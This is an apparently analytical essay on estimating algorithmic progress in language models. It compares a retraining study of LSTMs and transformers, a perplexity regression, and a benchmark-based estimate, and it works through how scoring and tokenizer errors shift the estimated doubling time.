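Normalisation also can't correct for memorised articles. From Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, the loss falls by 20 per cent, but from 8B to 70B, a similar increase in size, it falls by 44 per cent. The largest model may have memorised some of the test articles, which have been public for years. Taylor and McCoy fitted a curve to 13 of the models and found that ten times as many parameters roughly halves normalised perplexity. Any memorised text would exaggerate this benefit of size.

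## Retraining old and new models on the same text

Retraining old designs alongside new ones on the same text removes differences in training data, which remain when scores are converted to bits per byte. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with LSTMs and transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so better methods have helped small models far less than large ones. They later revised the paper with new fits, which changed many of its numbers.

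### The experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model:

- a one-layer LSTM, mostly with settings from Melis and colleagues' tuning experiments
- a "modern" transformer with components that are now standard
- a "retro" transformer, which is the modern one with early versions of four components

The four components are the activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer), the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range, the way the model represents token positions, and the learning rate schedule.

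| Setting | Transformers | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | C4, a public collection of web pages | C4 |
| Validation set | 500,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's, 50,257 entries | GPT-2's, 50,257 entries |
| Text read at a time | 128 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Training tokens per parameter | 40 | 40 |
| Dropout | None | None |
| Span for tracing errors back in training | 128 tokens | 32 tokens |
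| Weight decay (a pull of parameters towards zero) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The models' losses per token are comparable because every model uses the same text and tokenizer. The learning rate differs between designs because each has its own best rate. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes and fitted a curve to the best rates.

The models are tiny, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs in the revised version. By the usual formula, training the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. This scale is reasonable for testing old designs, since the AWD-LSTM's 750 passes through Penn Treebank took about 10¹⁷ operations.

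Before fitting their curves, Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 nats from every loss. This is their estimate of E, the loss on C4 that no model could remove. The value is an assumption of the analysis, but it should be the same for all the models because E depends on the text. Separate fits for the LSTM and the two transformers all gave values close to 1.9, and earlier studies of similar web text found values from 1.68 to 2.01. The researchers also tried values from 1.6 to 2.2 and report that this affected the total gain much less than changes in the slopes did.

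### A gap that grows with compute

The revised paper gives these curves, where C is training compute:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, so it grows 2.4-fold when the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

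| Compute saved by the modern transformer | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| At a loss of 5.3 (perplexity 200) | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
| At a loss of 4.4 (perplexity 81) | 26 times | 29 times |

The revised estimate at 2017 compute levels is about 77 times. The retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so nearly all of the difference in slope comes from replacing the LSTM.

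The later changes to the transformer had smaller effects. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation to the start of each layer reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. The newer way of representing positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, the newer activation function by 1.17, and the newer learning-rate schedule by less than 1.05.

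If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be about 3.4 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted curves give only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a new model than it did in its original setting. However, comparing the training runs directly gives 2.7 times, so most of the shortfall may come from how they calculated the 1.33.

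### From tiny models to a total for the field

To estimate total progress, Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of leading models and added two gains that they did not measure. One, based on published studies, is a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Another gain comes from dividing compute better between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Assuming that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the older advice wastes compute by a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹ operations and 7.3 at 10²³. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time.

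In the original version, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 6,930-fold. It is 21,400-fold at 2 × 10²³ operations, the compute assumed for a leading model in 2025. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer contributes a factor of 846 to the larger figure, and better use of compute contributes a factor of almost 10.

The total gains reported by Gundlach and colleagues (6,930-fold) and Ho and colleagues (22,000-fold) cover different periods. Ho and colleagues calculated theirs for the nine years from 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues' yearly rate of 2.23-fold spreads their total over 11 years. Gundlach and colleagues present the two totals as close, with a factor of 3.2 left to explain. Over 11 years, however, the 2.83-fold yearly rate that they attribute to Ho and colleagues would produce a gain of about 93,000-fold, which is 13 times their own total.

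The revised total for 2023 is lower, at 3,360-fold, which corresponds to a doubling time of 11.3 months over 11 years. This total is very sensitive to the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents. If that difference is a quarter smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with doubling times of 14.8 and 8.7 months respectively.

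The statistical intervals on the exponents are much narrower, at no more than ±0.001, but they leave out what Gundlach and colleagues consider the main uncertainties, such as imperfect tuning. The experiments also end at about a millionth of the compute assumed for 2025. Raising that assumption from 2 × 10²³ operations to 10²⁵, where Ho and colleagues put the frontier of early 2024, would widen the gap between LSTMs and transformers another 4.6-fold.

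A gap that grows with compute also makes a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. Suppose developers keep training the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would improve by about 63 per cent a year, according to the original paper, but it would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues from this that the eight-month doubling time is mostly an artefact, because it counts the growing benefit of one old invention as if it came from a series of new ones.

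### Sixty-fold or seven-fold?

Gundlach and colleagues write that their small-scale results are much lower than the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate for the transformer. This is almost certainly a misreading. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is the 7.2-fold gain mentioned earlier. Their March 2024 paper does mention a 61-fold gain, but as an example from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study, which compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 system on English-to-French translation.

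Ho and colleagues' summary on Epoch AI's website describes the transformer as worth almost two years of progress, which supports the lower figure. At a doubling time of eight months, a 7.2-fold gain takes 23 months, while a 60-fold gain would take almost four years.

A fair comparison therefore starts from the regression's 7.2-fold estimate, and it reverses the criticism. At small scale the two approaches agree. The step from the LSTM to the retro transformer is the closest match to what the regression estimates, since the regression tracks other improvements separately through publication dates. In the original paper, this step cuts the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by a factor of 4.7, which is inside the regression's interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At large scale, the retraining estimate is 846-fold for 2025, far higher than the regression's.

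Ho and colleagues' regression could hardly have detected such growth, because it multiplies a transformer's predicted loss by one constant factor, whatever the model's size. The factor lowers the loss by 4.6 per cent, which is equivalent to a large reduction in compute because the exponents in the equation are small. The estimated gain rises only from 6.6-fold at 10²² operations to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. If the transformer's true advantage grows with compute, most of that growth has to appear elsewhere in the fit, for example as progress over time.

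The regression's estimate is also more vulnerable to errors in the scores. At a loss of 4 nats, 4.6 per cent is 0.18 nats, or 17 per cent of perplexity. Changing the unit from words to word pieces can have a larger effect. If papers on transformers reported scores per word piece more often than papers on LSTMs did, some of the 7.2-fold gain would come from the tokenizer. Retraining with one tokenizer rules this out, so the agreement at small scale is mild evidence that this error did not dominate, but the interval is so wide that the error could still be considerable.

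### Which problems retraining solves

Retraining old and new models on the same text removes most of the problems with comparing published results. No model has to predict text prepared for a different kind of tokenizer, and any overlap between training and validation text is the same for every model. The researchers also know each model's exact size and compute.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test better tokenizers or better training data, which the 2024 regression counts as progress. They cite a finding that inefficient tokenization can raise training costs by 68 per cent, but leave it out of their total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions whether this figure is relevant, because it seems to describe an English-only tokenizer applied to many languages. For data, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found most web collections were within a factor of three of each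 other in training efficiency, but claimed a tenfold gain for its own improved collection.

The experiment also leaves out longer contexts. Every model reads 128 tokens at a time, which probably understates the advantage of transformers. The forum post points out that if the measured changes already explained nearly all of the estimated progress, almost nothing would be left for longer contexts to explain, so some of the figures must be wrong. The mismatch in periods leaves more of the progress for longer contexts to explain.

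Old methods are also hard to rebuild faithfully. Gundlach and colleagues describe their LSTM as a generic design that would have been available in 2012, but they trained it with AdamW, a later version of the Adam optimiser, and with settings from 2017. The baseline therefore includes some of the progress made between 2012 and 2017, so the total is too low for a period that starts in 2012.

They also switched off dropout, although the best LSTMs of the time relied on it. This was sensible for a text as large as C4, and it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But nobody used such an LSTM in 2017, so its results are weak evidence of how efficient the old models were on Penn Treebank.

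Conversely, the LSTM may be worse than it could have been, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly studied large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tested a two-layer version, which did worse at every size, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. The transformer's slope also varies between studies. Gundlach and colleagues' transformer exponent is close to those in a study that used the same tokenizer and similar data (0.092 to 0.106), while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text.

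### Measuring progress with task benchmarks

Another way to avoid the problems of perplexity is to stop using it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which shares its first author with the 2024 study, estimates progress from tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. A single test is useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale:

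score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope s. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. Models that took different tests can be compared as long as enough other models link the tests.

The next step relates capability to training compute:

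capability = k × ln(compute) + b

A higher b means better methods, because the model is more capable with the same compute. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, assuming that each generation used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each time, excluding those trained on another model's outputs, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, halving it every 4.6 months.

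The result depends heavily on k, as the table shows.

| Models used to find k | k | Gain per year (95% interval) | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 6.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 2.8 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 8.4 |

Each LLaMA generation provides only four models, and the overall range is 1 to 50 times a year. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also expect the estimate from all models to be too low. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so part of the gain from methods is counted in k. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20 times a year instead.

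Benchmark scores can also be hard to compare. Many come from outside sources that used different prompts and software, and developers may train for well-known tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for such training by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison would not detect contaminated training data that raised scores on both kinds of benchmark.

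### Why agreement proves little

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* claims that its estimate of 6 times a year is broadly consistent with the perplexity estimate. Whether it is depends on the version of the perplexity estimate. The March 2024 interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which excludes 6. For the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year, which easily includes 6. Because the range around the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone* is 1 to 50 times a year, almost any plausible rate would have counted as consistent.

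The row for all models gives 8.4 months, the same as the March 2024 estimate, but the researchers regard that estimate as biased. The match could therefore as easily come from a choice of method as from two accurate measurements.

The two estimates also cover different periods and different kinds of improvement. The perplexity record runs from 2012 to 2023, while the main benchmark analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. Benchmark scores include improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. These models use much more computation when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Some of what looks like better training may therefore be the effect of this extra computation.

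The measured benefit of better data also depends on the test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Nanochat was trained on selected educational pages, and the author guesses that this better data accounts for a factor of 8 and cheaper hardware for a factor of 6. The same data might have helped much less with perplexity on ordinary web text.

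Suppose, for example, that better pre-training saved a factor of 2 a year and later training stages another factor of 3. A perfect benchmark estimate would be 6 times a year. A perplexity estimate of 2.8 times a year would be 40 per cent too high, but readers could still call it broadly consistent with the benchmark estimate. They might doubt a correct perplexity estimate of 2 because it would be further from the benchmark estimate. To find out which estimate is wrong, researchers would need to apply both methods to the same models over the same years, with every perplexity in a common unit.

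## How errors in the scores change the estimated rate of progress

The 2024 estimate divides a yearly fall in loss by an exponent that describes how much a larger model or dataset helps. Scoring errors can change either number, sometimes in opposite directions. Nobody has established which scores are wrong, but the published coefficients are enough to calculate how much an error of a given size would change the estimate. Figures below without a named source are illustrative calculations from those coefficients, not published results.

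### Where an error ends up

Each published score can be written as

measured loss = true loss + error

Generous scoring, such as averaging over word pieces, makes the error negative, and harsh scoring, such as using a long stride, makes it positive.

The effect is easiest to see in a shorter version of the equation that keeps only the data term. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, uses the same simplification. With D for the number of training tokens and t for the year, taking logarithms gives

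ln(measured loss) = constant − β × ln D − h × t + (error / true loss)

The rate of progress is h/β. The March 2024 coefficients give 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year, which is a doubling time of 9.2 months. If changes in scoring lowered perplexity by 30 per cent in total, they reduced the loss by 0.36 nats, or about 10 per cent of a loss of 3.5 nats. The table shows the doubling time with this error removed.

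| How the 30 per cent arose | What the fit gets wrong | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing on average, but the interval is too wide | 9.2 months |
| Evenly over 11 years | h is too high | 12.4 months |
| Evenly as datasets grew from 1 million to 100 billion tokens | β is too high | 7.2 months |

In the last row, the fit attributes the effect of the generous scoring to larger datasets, so it overestimates β, whose true value is 0.031. A year of better methods is therefore equivalent to a larger increase in data than the fit implies, and progress is faster than estimated.

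Later models are usually trained on more data, so an error in real scores can be correlated with both a model's date and its amount of training data. The regression separates the two by comparing models of different dates trained on similar amounts of data, and models of similar dates trained on different amounts. An error therefore exaggerates progress if it makes later models look better relative to earlier ones trained on equally large datasets.

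### Random errors

Random errors can be large without moving the central estimate much. If a random quarter of the models had perplexities 30 per cent too low, the errors would have a standard deviation of 0.15 nats and would explain about half of the squared prediction error that Ho and colleagues report for their preferred equation. Without these errors, the typical prediction error would fall from 0.22 to 0.16 nats, and the interval around the central estimate would be roughly 30 per cent narrower.

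Noise matters more than usual because the exponents are small. The March interval for β runs from 0.023 to 0.062. With the other coefficients fixed, this range gives doubling times from 5.1 to 13.0 months, which covers most of the published interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The published interval doesn't cover systematic errors, however. If the later scores in the dataset are too favorable, they are also too favorable in nearly every random resample.

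### A steady drift with date

Suppose that changes in scoring lower the measured loss by a fraction d each year. This multiplies both terms of the full equation by e^(−d × t), so it adds d to both g and h. The corrected rate is

(g − d)/α + (h − d)/β

With no drift (d = 0), the March coefficients give a rate of 0.96 a year, which corresponds to the 8.7 months given earlier. With a drift of 1 per cent a year (d = 0.010), they give (0.004 − 0.010)/0.068 + (0.036 − 0.010)/0.040 = 0.56 a year, or about 15 months.

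| Yearly drift in loss | Yearly fall in perplexity, at a loss of 3.5 nats | Doubling time, March coefficients | Doubling time, NeurIPS coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| 0.25% | 0.9% | 9.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 10.9 months | 8.0 months |
| 1% | 3.4% | 14.8 months | 10.2 months |
| 1.5% | 5.1% | 22.9 months | 14.2 months |
| 2% | 6.8% | 50.5 months | 23.2 months |

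The last column sets the yearly improvement in the use of parameters to zero, because Ho and colleagues estimate it to be very close to zero in the NeurIPS version. As before, results calculated from the central coefficients differ slightly from the published medians.

A drift of 1 per cent is close to what a single 30 per cent fall in perplexity would produce if spread over 11 years, at 3.2 per cent a year. This drift would lower the yearly gain in effective compute from 2.6-fold to 1.75-fold, and the total gain over nine years from about 5,600-fold to about 160-fold. This is an upper-end illustration, because it assumes that every later score is affected and that the exponents stay fixed.

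### How good is the authors' defence?

Ho and colleagues argue that changes in evaluation can't plausibly lower perplexity by 10 per cent a year, roughly the amount they attribute to better methods. The calculation supports their view that the measured progress is not entirely an artefact. To reduce the March rate to zero, changes in scoring would have to lower the loss by 2.4 per cent a year, or perplexity by about 8 per cent. Over 11 years, those changes alone would lower perplexity by about 60 per cent.

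But scoring changes can distort the estimate without matching the effect of better methods, and the defence doesn't rule this out. A drift of 3.4 per cent of perplexity is about a third of the authors' 10 per cent, but it lengthens the doubling time by 70 per cent. This is partly because the fitted equation implies that perplexity falls by only about 7 per cent a year at this loss, so the drift is about half the yearly fall.

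Longer contexts are the most likely source of such a gradual drift. The paper's rough estimate of their effect corresponds to about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent of the loss each year, and subtracting it gives doubling times of 9.5 to 17 months. The upper end is probably too high for such short test documents, but the estimated rate at which methods are improving still depends considerably on whether longer contexts count as progress.

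### A jump that affects only some models

The switch to word pieces was a jump, and a straight-line fit doesn't spread a jump evenly over the years. If a jump occurs after a fraction q of a period of T years, and the models are evenly spread over the period, the fitted yearly slope is

jump × 6 × q × (1 − q) / T

If a record runs from 2012 to 2023 and the jump comes at the start of 2019, q is 7/11 and the slope is 1.4 times the simple average. A 30 per cent fall in perplexity then adds 0.045 nats a year to the trend, instead of 0.032. The real dataset has few models from before 2017, which would make the slope even steeper.

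The share of later models affected changes the estimated rate even more. The figures below are based on the March coefficients and the assumption that the affected models are a random selection apart from their dates.

| Share of models since 2019 with scores 30 per cent too low | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|
| All | 18.6 months |
| Half | 11.8 months |
| A quarter | 10.0 months |
| A tenth | 9.2 months |

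The true share of models from 2019 or later with scores per word piece is unknown, but it is unlikely to be close to 100%. Most models on each benchmark have vocabularies of nearly the same size, and some that use word pieces report scores per word. If the 25 models that Ho and colleagues scored themselves were the only ones with scores per piece, and at least 100 of the 231 models date from 2019 or later, the share would be no more than a quarter.

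Three other checks by Ho and colleagues bear on the question, though none was designed for it. The first allows the rate of progress to change at the start of a chosen year. A large jump in 2019 should make progress before 2020 look fast compared with progress afterwards. Ho and colleagues instead found slightly faster progress after every cutoff they tried, from 2016 to 2020. The difference was pronounced only for the 2017 cutoff. A later jump could explain it, but so could the sparse early data or the better-trained LSTMs of that year. They warn that the test is too weak to detect small effects.

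They also fitted the equation without transformers. Most of the remaining models are recurrent networks, which usually predict whole words, so the switch to word pieces should affect them less. The central estimate of the doubling time in March was 8.8 months, almost the same as for all models, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that methods are getting worse.

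The fit to models trained only on a benchmark's own training set is more informative. These models mostly use the benchmark's vocabulary, and the doubling time estimated from them is not longer than the estimate from all models. If scores per piece had greatly exaggerated progress, removing most of the general models should have lengthened the doubling time. The interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect, and some models in this group, such as an LSTM retrained with BERT's vocabulary, may also have scores per piece.

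### Errors that follow the amount of data

General models differ from benchmark-trained models in size far more than in date. WikiText-103 has about 100 million training tokens, while general models learn from billions. If only general models have scores per piece, the amount of training data predicts the error better than publication date does. Most of the error would then raise the exponents rather than the yearly fall, so the estimated rate would be too slow. Ho and colleagues mention only the opposite possibility, that the switch exaggerates progress.

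Whitfill works out the algebra for a related problem. The 2024 equation assumes that everyone publishing in the same year has equally good methods, but some developers are ahead, and the regression has no variable for their advantage. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to the data. The estimate of β is then too high and that of h too low, so the rate of progress is underestimated. If they use less data, the rate is overestimated.

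The proof assumes that dataset sizes have grown over time, that more data and better methods both lower the loss, that hidden quality is unrelated to date, and that the link between hidden quality and data isn't too strongly negative. A scoring error enters the equation in the same place as hidden quality, so the result also applies to it. Progress looks too slow if models with large datasets are scored too generously, and too fast if they are scored too harshly.

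Zero-shot evaluation made GPT-2's perplexity too high, so progress in 2019 seemed slower than it was. But if similar penalties affect most models with large datasets, the regression underestimates how much data helps. The estimated rate of progress is then faster, because it is calculated by dividing by a smaller exponent.

Whitfill also simulated a range of correlations between hidden quality and dataset size, running 1,000 simulations for each with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45 per cent a year. The regression estimate was 16.5 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 per cent with a correlation of −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these figures depend heavily on the simulation's assumption about how much hidden quality varies.

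The real correlation could be positive or negative. A company that is good at collecting data may also be good at designing algorithms, but a company with better algorithms may need less data to stay ahead.

### Are the exponents too small?

Whitfill suspects that errors in the scores make the estimated rate of progress too high. β is around 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but 0.040 in the March regression. Since the rate is h/β, Whitfill's "first-pass estimate" is that the 2024 study overstates progress about ninefold, though the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

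One such reason is that the experimental exponent applies only to the loss above the floor E, while the preferred 2024 equation has no floor. Suppose that the floor makes up 1.7 nats of a 3.5-nat loss and that the rest is split equally between the model term and the data term. The fall of 0.06 nats a year that the regression assigns to better use of data would then correspond to 0.19 a year with the experimental exponent, instead of 0.90. The overstatement would still be nearly fivefold.

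Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing floor explains their small exponents, because the exponents barely changed when they added one. But that fit estimated the floor on WikiText-103 as 0.000 nats, so it gives little evidence of how a realistic floor would affect the exponents.

Their preferred explanation is the range of the data. About 80 per cent of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, and in the middle of that range several scaling laws have similar slopes. They say their loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, close to the −0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. But the formula for an optimal division of compute, αβ/(α + β), gives only 0.025 with the March coefficients. If the true exponents were twice as large and the yearly fall in loss stayed the same, the doubling time would be 17 months.

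Scoring errors can't explain a difference of this size. For a true β of 0.080 to look like 0.040, scoring would have to raise perplexity by about 40 per cent with every tenfold increase in data. If a model trained on a million tokens were scored correctly, one trained on 100 billion would get a perplexity more than five times too high. None of the known differences in evaluation has nearly that large an effect. Hidden differences in methods, repeated passes over small datasets and the missing floor are more plausible causes.

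One remedy is to estimate the effect of scale separately, using models that differ in little else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the LLaMA generations. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the compute or the algorithm themselves, as Gundlach and colleagues do when they retrain old designs. A third remedy is to find something that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their methods.

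### Counting parameters and tokens

Tokenizers also change the equation's inputs, including the parameter count. A word-level model needs a table with a row of numbers for every word in its vocabulary. For WikiText-103's 267,735 words and 400 numbers per word, the table has 107 million parameters, which is 59 per cent of the total in an LSTM with 182 million parameters.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, the same table would have 12 million parameters and the whole model 87 million. If both models predicted the text equally well, the equation would imply that methods had improved enough to halve the model's size. At the March rate, this equals about nine months of progress. Baevski and Auli's untied transformers are a real example, as the word-piece model had 43 per cent fewer parameters than the word model and predicted slightly better.

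Part of this saving is real, because a model must calculate a score for every vocabulary entry before each prediction, and a smaller vocabulary means fewer scores. But looking up a word in the input table takes almost no computation. The usual estimate of compute, 6 × P × D, assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, so it overestimates the compute used by models with a large separate input table.

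The number of training tokens has a small effect in the opposite direction. If splitting words into pieces produces 10 per cent more training tokens, the model appears to have learned from 10 per cent more data, which hides about five weeks of progress at the March rate. The corresponding change in the score has a far larger effect.

Errors in the counts can be larger. The 2019 paper by Wang, Li and Smola lists about 100 times too many training tokens for Penn Treebank. If the dataset contained this figure, the equation would predict a loss about 0.3 nats lower than with the correct count. BERT's vocabulary lowered the score by 0.36 nats, so the two errors would nearly cancel and the model would not look like an outlier.

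When a paper didn't state the number of parameters, Ho and colleagues took it from an earlier model that the paper followed, looked for it in other papers, or calculated it from the description of the network. Random mistakes in these counts push the exponents towards zero and so make progress look faster. The effect is small unless the mistakes are large compared with the differences between models. If parameter counts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, while models from similar years typically differed in size by a factor of 7, α would be only about 4 per cent too low.

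### The distortions compared

The next table gives the likely effect of each distortion on the fitted rate, which can differ from its effect on the raw scores. "Confidence" means confidence in the direction of the effect.

| Source of error | Size | Timing and models affected | Effect on the estimated rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores averaged over word pieces | Perplexity 30% lower in the best-known example | Mainly from 2019; share unknown | Too fast if many benchmark-trained models switched; too slow if mainly general models did | Low |
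| Longer contexts | Loss falls each year by 10 to 60% as much as from better methods | Gradual | Too fast, if longer contexts don't count as progress | Moderate |
| Wikipedia text added to general training data | Perplexity 13 to 32% lower | General models after GPT-2 | Too fast as a measure of general prediction, but few models are affected | Moderate |
| Memorised test articles | Probably small for models up to 8 billion parameters | Large general models | Unclear, because the error follows both size and date | Low |
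| Dynamic evaluation | Perplexity 11 to 42% lower | Best-known cases in 2017 and 2018 | Little, because these years are near the middle of the record | Moderate |
| Zero-shot scoring on altered text | Perplexity perhaps 10% higher or more on Penn Treebank | General models from 2019 | Slightly too fast if it lowers the exponents; too slow if it mainly follows date | Low |
| Longer stride | Perplexity 18% higher for a stride of 1,024 instead of 512 | Some large transformers | As for zero-shot scoring, but weaker with long contexts | Low |
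| Unknown-word symbols | Perplexity about 29% lower on WikiText-2 than on WikiText-103's version of the text, in an illustrative case | Whole period | Little, because each benchmark has its own constants | High |
| Smaller vocabulary tables | Parameter count roughly halved in the LSTM example | Models that switched to word pieces | Slightly too fast | Moderate |
| More training tokens from the same text | 6 to 30% more | Models that switched to word pieces | Very slightly too slow | High |

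Adding up the rows would be misleading, because several affect the same models and their combined effect depends on which models those are. Word pieces and longer contexts are the most likely to move the estimate by several months. Checking the original papers could settle the effect of word pieces, but the main dispute about longer contexts is over what to count as progress.

### Recoding the dataset

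No published reanalysis appears to have done this. Whitfill uses the dataset's sizes and dates but generates artificial losses, and doesn't examine the units of the real ones. The authors' data review for the NeurIPS version changed the preferred estimate by more than a drift of 0.5 per cent a year would, which shows that such work can matter.

A researcher could adapt Whitfill's simulation to estimate how much the missing units matter before looking any up. The new version would keep the real sizes, dates and losses, mark some of the later models as scored per piece, convert their losses to a word-level average and refit the equation. Marking only general models would show how far the exponents move, and marking benchmark-trained models as well would show how much the yearly fall changes. If the doubling time hardly changed in either case, the missing units would matter little.

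If the estimated rate did change, the next step would be to look up the models that influence it most, which are likely to be the newest and largest ones and any benchmark-trained models whose vocabulary differs from the benchmark's own. The public dataset records vocabulary sizes, so models with a different vocabulary should be easy to find. If a paper averages over pieces but doesn't report how many there are, running its tokenizer on the public test set would give the number.
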